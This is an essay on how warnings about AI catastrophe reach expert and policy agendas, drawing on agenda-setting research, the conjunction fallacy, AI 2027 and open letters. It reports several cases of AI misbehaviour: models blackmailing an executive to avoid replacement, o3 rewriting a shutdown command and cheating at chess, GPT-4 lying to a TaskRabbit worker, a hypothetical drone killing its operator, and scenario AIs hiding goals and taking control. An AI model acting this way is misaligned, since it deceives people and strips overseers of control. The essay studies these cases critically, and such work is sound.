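# How public communication about AI catastrophe shapes expert and policy agendas

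## How a warning about AI becomes an item on an agenda

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warned in *The Problem* that an AI far more capable than people, with goals that do not match theirs, would act to "disempower and wipe out humanity". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read the text as a call for governments to act together to halt or strictly regulate the development of such systems.

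Warnings about AI catastrophe reach the public as stories, probability estimates, open letters and resignations. The people who issue them want them to lead to action, such as a research programme, a law or a treaty. Sometimes action follows, and people then disagree about whether the warning contributed much to it.

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. It may come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that act on their own. Existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. An engineered disease that killed five million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it, so evidence that AI could help someone make such a disease is not enough to show that AI could cause human extinction.

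An agenda is the short list of problems that a government, a funder or a research field is actively working on at a given time. *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, uses a definition by the political scientist John Kingdon, who included the problems to which officials are paying "some serious attention". The matching idea for individuals is salience, which is how much a concern weighs against a person's other concerns. Salience differs from agreement, because someone can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and then not think about it again for a long time.

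Framing means presenting a problem so that one cause, one kind of harm and one kind of remedy stand out. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare MIRI's text with two others. The investor Marc Andreessen treats AI as the source of future abundance and regulation as the danger. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from the harm that technology does to marginalised communities, and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems altogether. The three texts lead to incompatible policies for the same technology. A close reading of them cannot show whether any of them influenced a government.

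The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine able to outdo any person at intellectual work could also design better machines. He called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge spread the idea in 1993, and Ray Kurzweil did so in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), to the problem of controlling such a machine, and an open letter in January 2015 called for research on it. A letter demanding a pause in AI development and a one-sentence statement about extinction followed in 2023. MIRI's leaders published a book in 2025, and warnings from insiders, including a resignation, followed in September 2026.

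### What the press can move

Agenda-setting is the process by which attention, especially in the press, changes which problems people and institutions treat as important. McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also collected political news from the five newspapers, two news magazines and two television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's campaign coverage. They then sorted the answers and stories into the same 15 categories and compared how much emphasis voters and the news gave to each.

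The correlation between the voters' priorities and the media's was .967 for prominent stories and .979 for minor ones, where 1 means complete agreement. But the study's tables list only five main issues, and high correlations come more easily with so few points. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned towards a candidate were just absorbing news about that candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own side.

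McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that correlations do not prove the effect. Press and voters might both have been reacting to the same events, though McCombs and Shaw argued that hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign except through the media. Editors might also have been covering what readers already cared about. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely because journalists and audiences usually differ over what is news, and because none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. Their first argument applies only partly to AI. Few people can look inside an AI laboratory, but anyone can open a chatbot and draw conclusions without reading a newspaper.

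Ten years later, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) described the evidence as muddled in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They argued that measurements taken at a single point cannot capture a process that unfolds over time, and ran experiments instead. On four consecutive days, residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched what they believed was the previous evening's news, which the researchers had secretly edited. In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of added stories about weak American defences, and 15 others saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight national problems, while its position in the other group's ranking did not change.

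A second experiment gave similar results for defence and pollution, but not for inflation. Participants had already rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20 before they watched anything, so coverage had little room to raise the rating.

These were small groups in converted university offices, but a much larger trial had a similar result. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small outlets and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Twitter discussion of the policy area they covered rose by about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week.

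Getting people to talk about a problem is easier than changing what they want done about it. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a major outlet, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Editorial choices had large effects on what readers knew, but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. None of the experiments concerned AI. If the same pattern holds for AI, a well-covered warning should make people more aware of the danger and readier to discuss it, but may leave their views on regulation roughly unchanged.

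### Problems, proposals and politics

Public attention is only one of the things that governments respond to. Kingdon's account of the rest, published in 1984, built on a theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers drift about separately and meet partly by chance. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, sets out the three "streams" that Kingdon saw running through government at the same time:

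- Problems: conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, because statistics worsen, an existing programme disappoints or something dramatic happens.
- Proposals: remedies that analysts, academics and officials work out, often well before anyone in power asks for them.
- Politics: elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups, and what politicians believe the public mood to be.

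In Kingdon's model, an issue gets onto the agenda when three streams (problems, policies and politics) meet during a brief "policy window". Kingdon gave a large role to policy entrepreneurs, people who spend time, money and reputation attaching a proposal they favour to whatever problem has officials' attention. Suppose a group of lawyers has drafted a scheme for licensing the largest AI systems and nobody wants it. Two years later, a new model alarms the public, a minister needs something to announce, and the lawyers have a finished draft. The public alarm, the minister's need and the draft all help put licensing on the agenda.

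A proposal that reaches the agenda is still far from becoming law. Signé describes later work by Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's window into an "agenda window", when a problem is paired with a proposal, and a "decision window", when supporters must win enough party votes and get the proposal past anyone with a veto. A warning about AI could succeed completely at the first stage, leading to hearings and summits, and still fail at the second.

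A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and gives advocates an opening. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, trace the term to Kingdon, who used it loosely enough to cover a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. They prefer the narrower definition by Thomas Birkland, one of their co-authors. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

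The term includes "potential" because many disasters do not change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly capture attention and seldom lead to new policy, because rival advocates promote competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's criteria either, because it came on slowly and experts had expected it.

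AI catastrophe fits the idea of a focusing event awkwardly, because the event that would draw the most attention is the one everybody is trying to prevent. Under Birkland's clause about future harm, a lesser accident or a startling demonstration could also count. An open letter might pass as a symbol under Kingdon's definition, but it is hard to count as an event under Birkland's, because its signatories are describing a danger and nothing has yet gone wrong.

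Kingdon's model is easy to apply in hindsight, and this weakness matters for any claim about influence. Once a law has passed, a determined analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, and conclude that a window was open. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who use the framework themselves, counted 334 articles applying it between 2014 and 2022 and acknowledge the complaint that researchers define and measure its main concepts inconsistently. The model helps identify what else to look for besides the warning, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

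### From a scenario to a law

Together, the two theories suggest a chain of events. Someone describes how AI could do enormous harm. A speaker presents the description to an audience, reporters cover it, the public and officials notice, and researchers or governments change what they work on. Each link needs its own evidence, because what looks like an effect of the warning may have another cause.

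| Link | What would show that it worked | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | In a randomised trial, readers of the story remember it, repeat it or worry more than readers of a dry summary | The story travels because a celebrity told it |
| Speaker | The same words move people more under one name than under another | The speaker chose a week when AI was already in the news |
| Press | Coverage of this particular danger grows faster than coverage of AI in general | A new product fills the news and reporters need quotes |
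| Public | More people name AI, unprompted, among the country's main problems | People agree when a pollster suggests it |
| Officials | Wording or proposals from the warning turn up in drafts, minutes or testimony | Officials cite the warning in support of a plan they already had |
| Research | Grants, hiring and papers shift, and the people responsible give the warning as a reason | A funder already held the view, or new models made the work possible |
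| Policy | A rule passes that other pressures do not explain | Industry or the governing party wanted the rule anyway |

Domain experts, people with research or practical experience in the field a claim is about, can test the claim at any point. Testing a warning about an engineered virus, for example, takes a virologist as well as a computer scientist. Expert testing has worked if the speaker amends the claim, reporters qualify it, or officials order an assessment before they act. It may also come too late, after the scenario has already influenced the public.

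In practice, a warning can skip steps on its way to the agenda. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers and found preliminary signs that academics were steering the AI debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. An advocate can also bypass the press and contact legislators directly. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2021 that sent emails about AI to American state legislators, about 7,300 of them according to the pair's later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Compared with basic information about the organisation behind the emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. This is good causal evidence, but the outcome is modest, since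 engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The stories concerned matters such as competition with China and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and none of the emails asked legislators to consider extinction.

### Why coming first proves little

Timing, the usual evidence that a warning influenced policy, rarely separates the warning's effect from that of other events around the same time. The 2023 call for a pause came out a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, so later government action could have been a response to either. New capabilities can alarm officials directly, and so can an incident in which an AI system does visible harm. Corporate money may also explain a policy change. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote some problems over others, offer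 their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Party politics matters too, since a change of government can create or end an AI policy even if nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

A warning can also come before a policy without causing it. Policy entrepreneurs watch for openings, so an experienced campaigner will publish when officials already look ready to act.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with tweets from members of the US Congress and articles in the *New York Times* from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, congressional tweeting about AI was 22.4 percent above its average. With a similar rise in *Times* coverage, it was 13.1 percent above average. The larger increase amounts to about one and a half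 extra tweets a week from all of Congress. Schiff warned that outside events could be driving both public and congressional attention.

More usefully, he also looked at how AI was framed. Public and congressional attention were linked for AI in general and for AI as a source of economic growth. For ethical and social concerns, the category in which he placed safety, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. This was before ChatGPT, and the pattern may have changed since. Still, it is a reason to be careful with any graph that shows politicians mentioning AI more often after a warning about extinction, because they may be talking about jobs or China.

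Better evidence usually comes from documents and from comparing cases. Dated drafts can show whether a proposal existed before the warning, and officials' notes can show whom they met and what they took from the meeting. A well-publicised warning reaches many countries in the same week, so if only one of them acts, the explanation has to include something about that country. The comparison should also include the easily forgotten warnings that led to no action. Good's central argument has been in print since 1965, and half a century later the signatories of an open letter were still asking for research on the problem. The argument hardly changed in that time, so it cannot by itself explain why governments acted in a particular year.

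## Why concrete scenarios spread and persuade

In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) presented Good's sixty-year-old idea of an intelligence explosion as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research. In one of its two endings, those systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Millions of people have read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that the subject "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument, and that a scenario is more compelling to read all the way through.

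He is probably right, but the details that hold a reader's attention can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Psychologists measured this effect long before *AI 2027* was published.

### How details change a judgement of probability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic. In one of their tests, people estimated how many seven-letter words end in "ing" and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. The estimates for "ing" were three times as high, because words ending in "ing" are easier to call to mind. But every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the "ing" words can't be more common.

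There hasn't been an AI catastrophe, so people have no memory of one to draw on. A story can take the place of that memory. Someone who has read about OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", has an example ready the next time the subject comes up.

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman published a related finding that bears more directly on scenarios. People often judge A and B together to be more likely than B alone when A looks like a good explanation for B. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, because two events can't both happen more often than one of them happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)).

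In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome is only one of the ways the first could happen, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. The table gives this result and two others as geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high guesses than ordinary averages are. Students answered the question about the flood.

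| Event in 1983 | Judged chance of the event alone | Judged chance with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake causing it |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. An invasion of Poland was a less obvious reason for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend diplomatic relations. If they were right, a story changes people's estimates most when it supplies a cause they would not have thought of, and most people have never tried to work out how an AI system might take over a country.

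None of the forecasters contradicted himself, because each answered only one version of the question. Someone who had forgotten about Poland might reasonably have raised his estimate of a diplomatic break once the question reminded him. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and a scenario would have been a good way to correct it. This defence doesn't apply to the doctors in another of the experiments, who saw both versions. Asked to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them, they tended to put "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91 percent made this error. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their own mistakes, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

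Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story about AI has six steps. A company builds a system that can do AI research, the system improves quickly, it ends up with goals that nobody intended, it hides them, governments come to depend on it, and it uses that position to take control. If each step has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the first two steps together have a 49 percent chance and the whole story has about a 12 percent chance (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). But the story may seem more likely to a reader as it grows, because each new step gives the previous one a consequence and makes the story more coherent.

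Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI for more than two decades, criticized other people's futurism in *Burdensome Details* for including specifics they couldn't support. He imagines a forecaster whose scenario includes an arms race with China, as *AI 2027* does, and interrupts to ask how the forecaster knows it will be China.

Asking for counts instead of percentages can help people avoid rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the second question the higher number. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and to 11 percent among people who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone reading a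 scenario could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures each step would happen.

Multiplication can also mislead, because a critic can make almost any future look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a middling probability. The 12 percent also applies only to that one story. If there were five independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 12 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 percent. Completely refuting one route would lower the total only to 40 percent. Biologists who found a fatal flaw in the engineered virus of economics writer Noah Smith's scenario, or chemists who found one in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology, would rule out only one route.

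Tversky and Kahneman give this reply some support, warning that thinking in scenarios can make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A reader may therefore overestimate the probability of the scenario described and underestimate the combined probability of all the possible scenarios.

The weak point is the assumption that the routes are separate. Most stories about AI takeover require a system far more capable than people, and most require it to have goals its makers didn't intend. If all five routes begin with the same 70 percent step, the total is about 42 percent, which is still high, but refuting that step refutes all five. Arguments about whether such a system is possible, or whether its makers could control it, therefore matter much more than arguments about the particular weapon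 in a story.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known story about AI catastrophe takes up a few sentences of a six-page conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). In it, Bostrom lists ways in which a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One is that it need not have humanlike motives. It could have an entirely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the same example to show how well-meaning programmers might mistakenly create a system that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

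Bostrom used paperclips to illustrate an argument, not to make a forecast. In his scenario, a very capable system pursues a harmless-sounding goal and destroys people as a side effect, without hating them. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that he chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. This keeps the reader's attention on the structure of the argument.

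The conjunction fallacy is almost irrelevant to the paperclip example, since hardly anybody comes away thinking that death by paperclip is likely. The example is easy to remember but also easy to laugh at. *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, an article carried by Innovation Toronto, opened by remarking that, as doomsday scenarios go, this one "does not sound terribly frightening". The writer called it "apparently silly" but said that it made a serious point. Readers who dismiss the example as silly miss Bostrom's claim that a machine can be intelligent without having good sense about goals. Even those who take the point learn only that such a machine is conceivable, not how probable it is.

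The rest of the paper is less well known than its paperclip example, and readers who know only that example would be unlikely to guess Bostrom's conclusion. He weighed whether to speed up or delay superintelligence and concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it might protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war.

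### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027* takes the opposite approach and tells a story full of specific details. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, working with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. AI Futures Project says the work drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

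In the story, OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027. China steals the company's model, which tightens the race between the two countries. By the end of the year OpenBrain has a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A whistleblower leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company doesn't slow down, and the AI systems eventually use a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company changes course and things turn out well, though Lifland says he and his co-authors could not write a good ending that didn't need some luck.

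Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors had forced themselves to choose one specific set of goals for the AI, and gave that choice perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. He also described a problem with writing a scenario by choosing the most likely outcome for each month. If an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, any given month will probably pass without one, but the chance of at least one over five years is about 84 percent. They couldn't know which event to include, and critics could ridicule any they chose, but Lifland thinks they should probably have included more of them anyway.

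He defends the ending by arguing that many routes lead to it. Once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything, he considers the outcome "overdetermined", and the biological weapon is only the mechanism those systems happened to pick. But he is referring to people losing control. Asked whether a misaligned AI would really kill everyone, he put the chance at less than 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. He also said that many of the authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. So even if everything before it came true, they thought the event readers are most likely to remember was about as likely as not.

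Public discussion focused instead on the year in the title. The year 2027 was the mode of the authors' forecast, the single year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they thought the chance reached 50 percent, was later because they also gave some weight to much later dates. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The table shows how two authors' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) changed, using dates from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

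| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the change as a postponement of doomsday. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". AI Futures Project objected to a nearly identical headline in the *Guardian* and to articles in other papers. Reporters had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the shift look bigger than it was, and had credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's settings in the group's forecasting model. Lifland attributes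 the second mistake to Kokotajlo being more famous. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Putting a year in the scenario's title also encouraged readers to treat it as a prediction.

The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines automated coding as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again and estimated that real progress was roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. It also listed incorrect predictions, including the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects under state control in mid-2026, which had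 apparently not happened. The group called its forecast of public salience its "biggest predictive error" because the survey it used to track salience showed no increase, although it suspects it chose the wrong survey.

That is a good record for such a specific forecast, and better than a reader who saw only the January headlines would expect. But it supports the early part of the story much more than the end. AI Futures Project says that the forecast up to 2026 mostly extends existing trends and that uncertainty grows substantially afterwards. If coding progresses roughly on schedule, we learn little about what goals a later system would have.

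The authors wanted debate as well as readers, so they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that he was somewhat disappointed with the responses, particularly given how much attention the story received. Rodriguez and Cox name Vice President JD Vance among the story's readers, and Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it and that the subject worried him. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The story contains arguments for both slowing down and fearing China, and a reader can take away either one.

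### The rogue drone

Readers of *AI 2027* at least knew it was fiction. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. Its training had rewarded it for destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

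The society published the story in its report on the summit, and a screenshot spread on Twitter. On 2 June the society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to realise that the outcome was plausible.

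His mistake was to present a thought experiment as a test result, which would have shown that a military system had actually treated its supervisors as an obstacle. The thought experiment only illustrates a real difficulty, that a system rewarded for one thing may behave this way. The tower made the story more convincing, just as Poland did for the forecasters' scenario. It shows the drone finding a way round the new rule, as a listener who has accepted the first half would expect.

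According to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, Hamilton offered the anecdote as an example of why people need to be able to trust advanced autonomous weapons, but the headline likened the drone to the Terminator. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of articles and posts. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people default to frames they already have. They did not study the drone story, but it may be an example, since people who have seen *The Terminator* can easily understand a story about a machine that kills its operator.

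### Blackmail, shutdown and the chimpanzees

Two years later, researchers had real experiments to report. In mid-2025 Anthropic put AI models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Anthropic reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) that its own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs of one version of the test, though the company said it knew of no such case in real use. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown command, including in 7 out of 100 runs in which its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

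These results made excellent stories, which worried a group at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals a system's developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous sixteen-sign sentence was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

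Summerfield and colleagues' best example of an anecdote exaggerated beyond its evidence predates the blackmail tests. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, and had lied by posing as a blind person. The *New York Times* used the episode in an article headed "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". Summerfield and colleagues say that people who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, or that the researcher browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. The full transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what other hints the model had.

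Their objection to the blackmail test is different, since Anthropic did report how often the behaviour occurred. Anthropic's researchers measured that rate in a story they had written, which ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, as they acknowledged in their supplementary materials. A rate of 96 percent in such a story is very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. A reader who remembers the executive and his affair but forgets how the researchers built the scenario is using the availability heuristic.

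Summerfield and colleagues argued that shutdown experiments seem menacing largely because of the story around them. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to let itself be switched off has conflicting instructions, and it wavers between them. They wrote that if the instructions had been about which of two desserts to recommend, the wavering would be formally the same, but nobody would see it as a threat to humanity. This argument seems only partly right. It gives a fair reason to doubt that the model wants to survive, but an engineer who needs a machine to stop has a problem if it settles conflicting instructions by disabling the off switch, whatever is going on inside it.

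They did not dismiss all the evidence. In a test where models played chess against a very strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, and they accepted this as evidence of cheating. They also gave reasons why scheming is possible in theory, and said they wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously. Their criticism applied to the evidence as it stood in July 2025. The chimpanzee research is also a memorable story, and it shows how a research field can fool itself, but it can't establish whether research on AI scheming has done so.

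### Two films and a novel at the White House

No one has traced an order to Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. There is better evidence that three earlier stories influenced a president.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he is playing a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, according to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at length at a White House meeting with members of Congress about nuclear weapons. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer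 security.

This is the strongest of the three cases, because a particular question led to a particular inquiry. But the directive came fifteen months after the film, and it concentrates on foreign governments, terrorists and criminals who might exploit government systems, with no mention of anyone like the boy in the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had already warned about the security of networked computers in 1967, and the film's screenwriters had consulted him. By Kaplan's account, the film brought Ware's warning to the president after sixteen years in which it had not reached him through the Pentagon.

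In early 1998 Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. The *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad write in *Germs* (2001) that the novel alarmed him and that he asked officials how plausible it was. On 10 April he and several cabinet members met a group of outside specialists, including the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the genome researcher Craig Venter. The group favoured stockpiling vaccines and drugs. In May Clinton announced a government stockpile, and in June he asked Congress for $294 million more to counter biological and chemical terrorism.

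Clinton responded sensibly to a frightening novel by consulting people who understood viruses. But Lederberg had been warning about biological weapons for decades, so the meeting was unlikely to produce a sceptical answer. There were also plenty of other reasons to act. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, Iraq had admitted to a biological weapons programme, and officials had struggled with a simulated attack in a government exercise in March 1998. The novel may explain why Clinton took a personal interest that spring, but it is much harder to show that there would have been no stockpile without it.

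The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden on AI is a single remark by Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. At Camp David in 2023, the two watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. When Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, Reed told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Nobody has described a question Biden asked or an instruction he gave because of the film. Biden may also have been worried before he saw it, as Reed's wording suggests. Biden had met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, before the film came out, and on 21 July, nine days after its American release, the White House said it was already working on an executive order.

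## Prominent advocates and open letters

Reagan asked a general about *WarGames*, and Clinton asked people who worked on genes and viruses about *The Cobra Event*. A politician who wants to know whether AI could end humanity has no equivalent person to ask, because nobody has experience of a machine far more capable than people. The people who get heard have other kinds of standing. Some have thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone else. Others are famous, helped invent the technology, run a company that sells it, or have just quit such a company.

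### Who gets a hearing

Yudkowsky and Bostrom are theorists who know the argument about AI catastrophe at first hand, including its steps, the objections to it and how good the replies are. Neither runs a laboratory that trains large AI models. Both men's reputations depend on the argument, and Yudkowsky also has a book to sell, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025, with Nate Soares), and a nonprofit to fund. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and noted his early funding from Peter Thiel, an investor who has said that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist". Theorists can have a large effect by reaching a few well-placed readers. In 2015 Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI and now runs it, wrote on his blog that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

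Stephen Hawking was a physicist with no particular knowledge of AI and no AI company to promote. When he warned that superintelligence could end the human race, people listened because of his fame. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that audiences treated these warnings with "guru-like gravitas".

Elon Musk is just as famous but knows the AI business from the inside, having co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and he has a great deal of money at stake. He later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In April 2026 he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only protection was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. His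 name also draws attention. When more than 1,100 people called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Fortune (2023) opened its report with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

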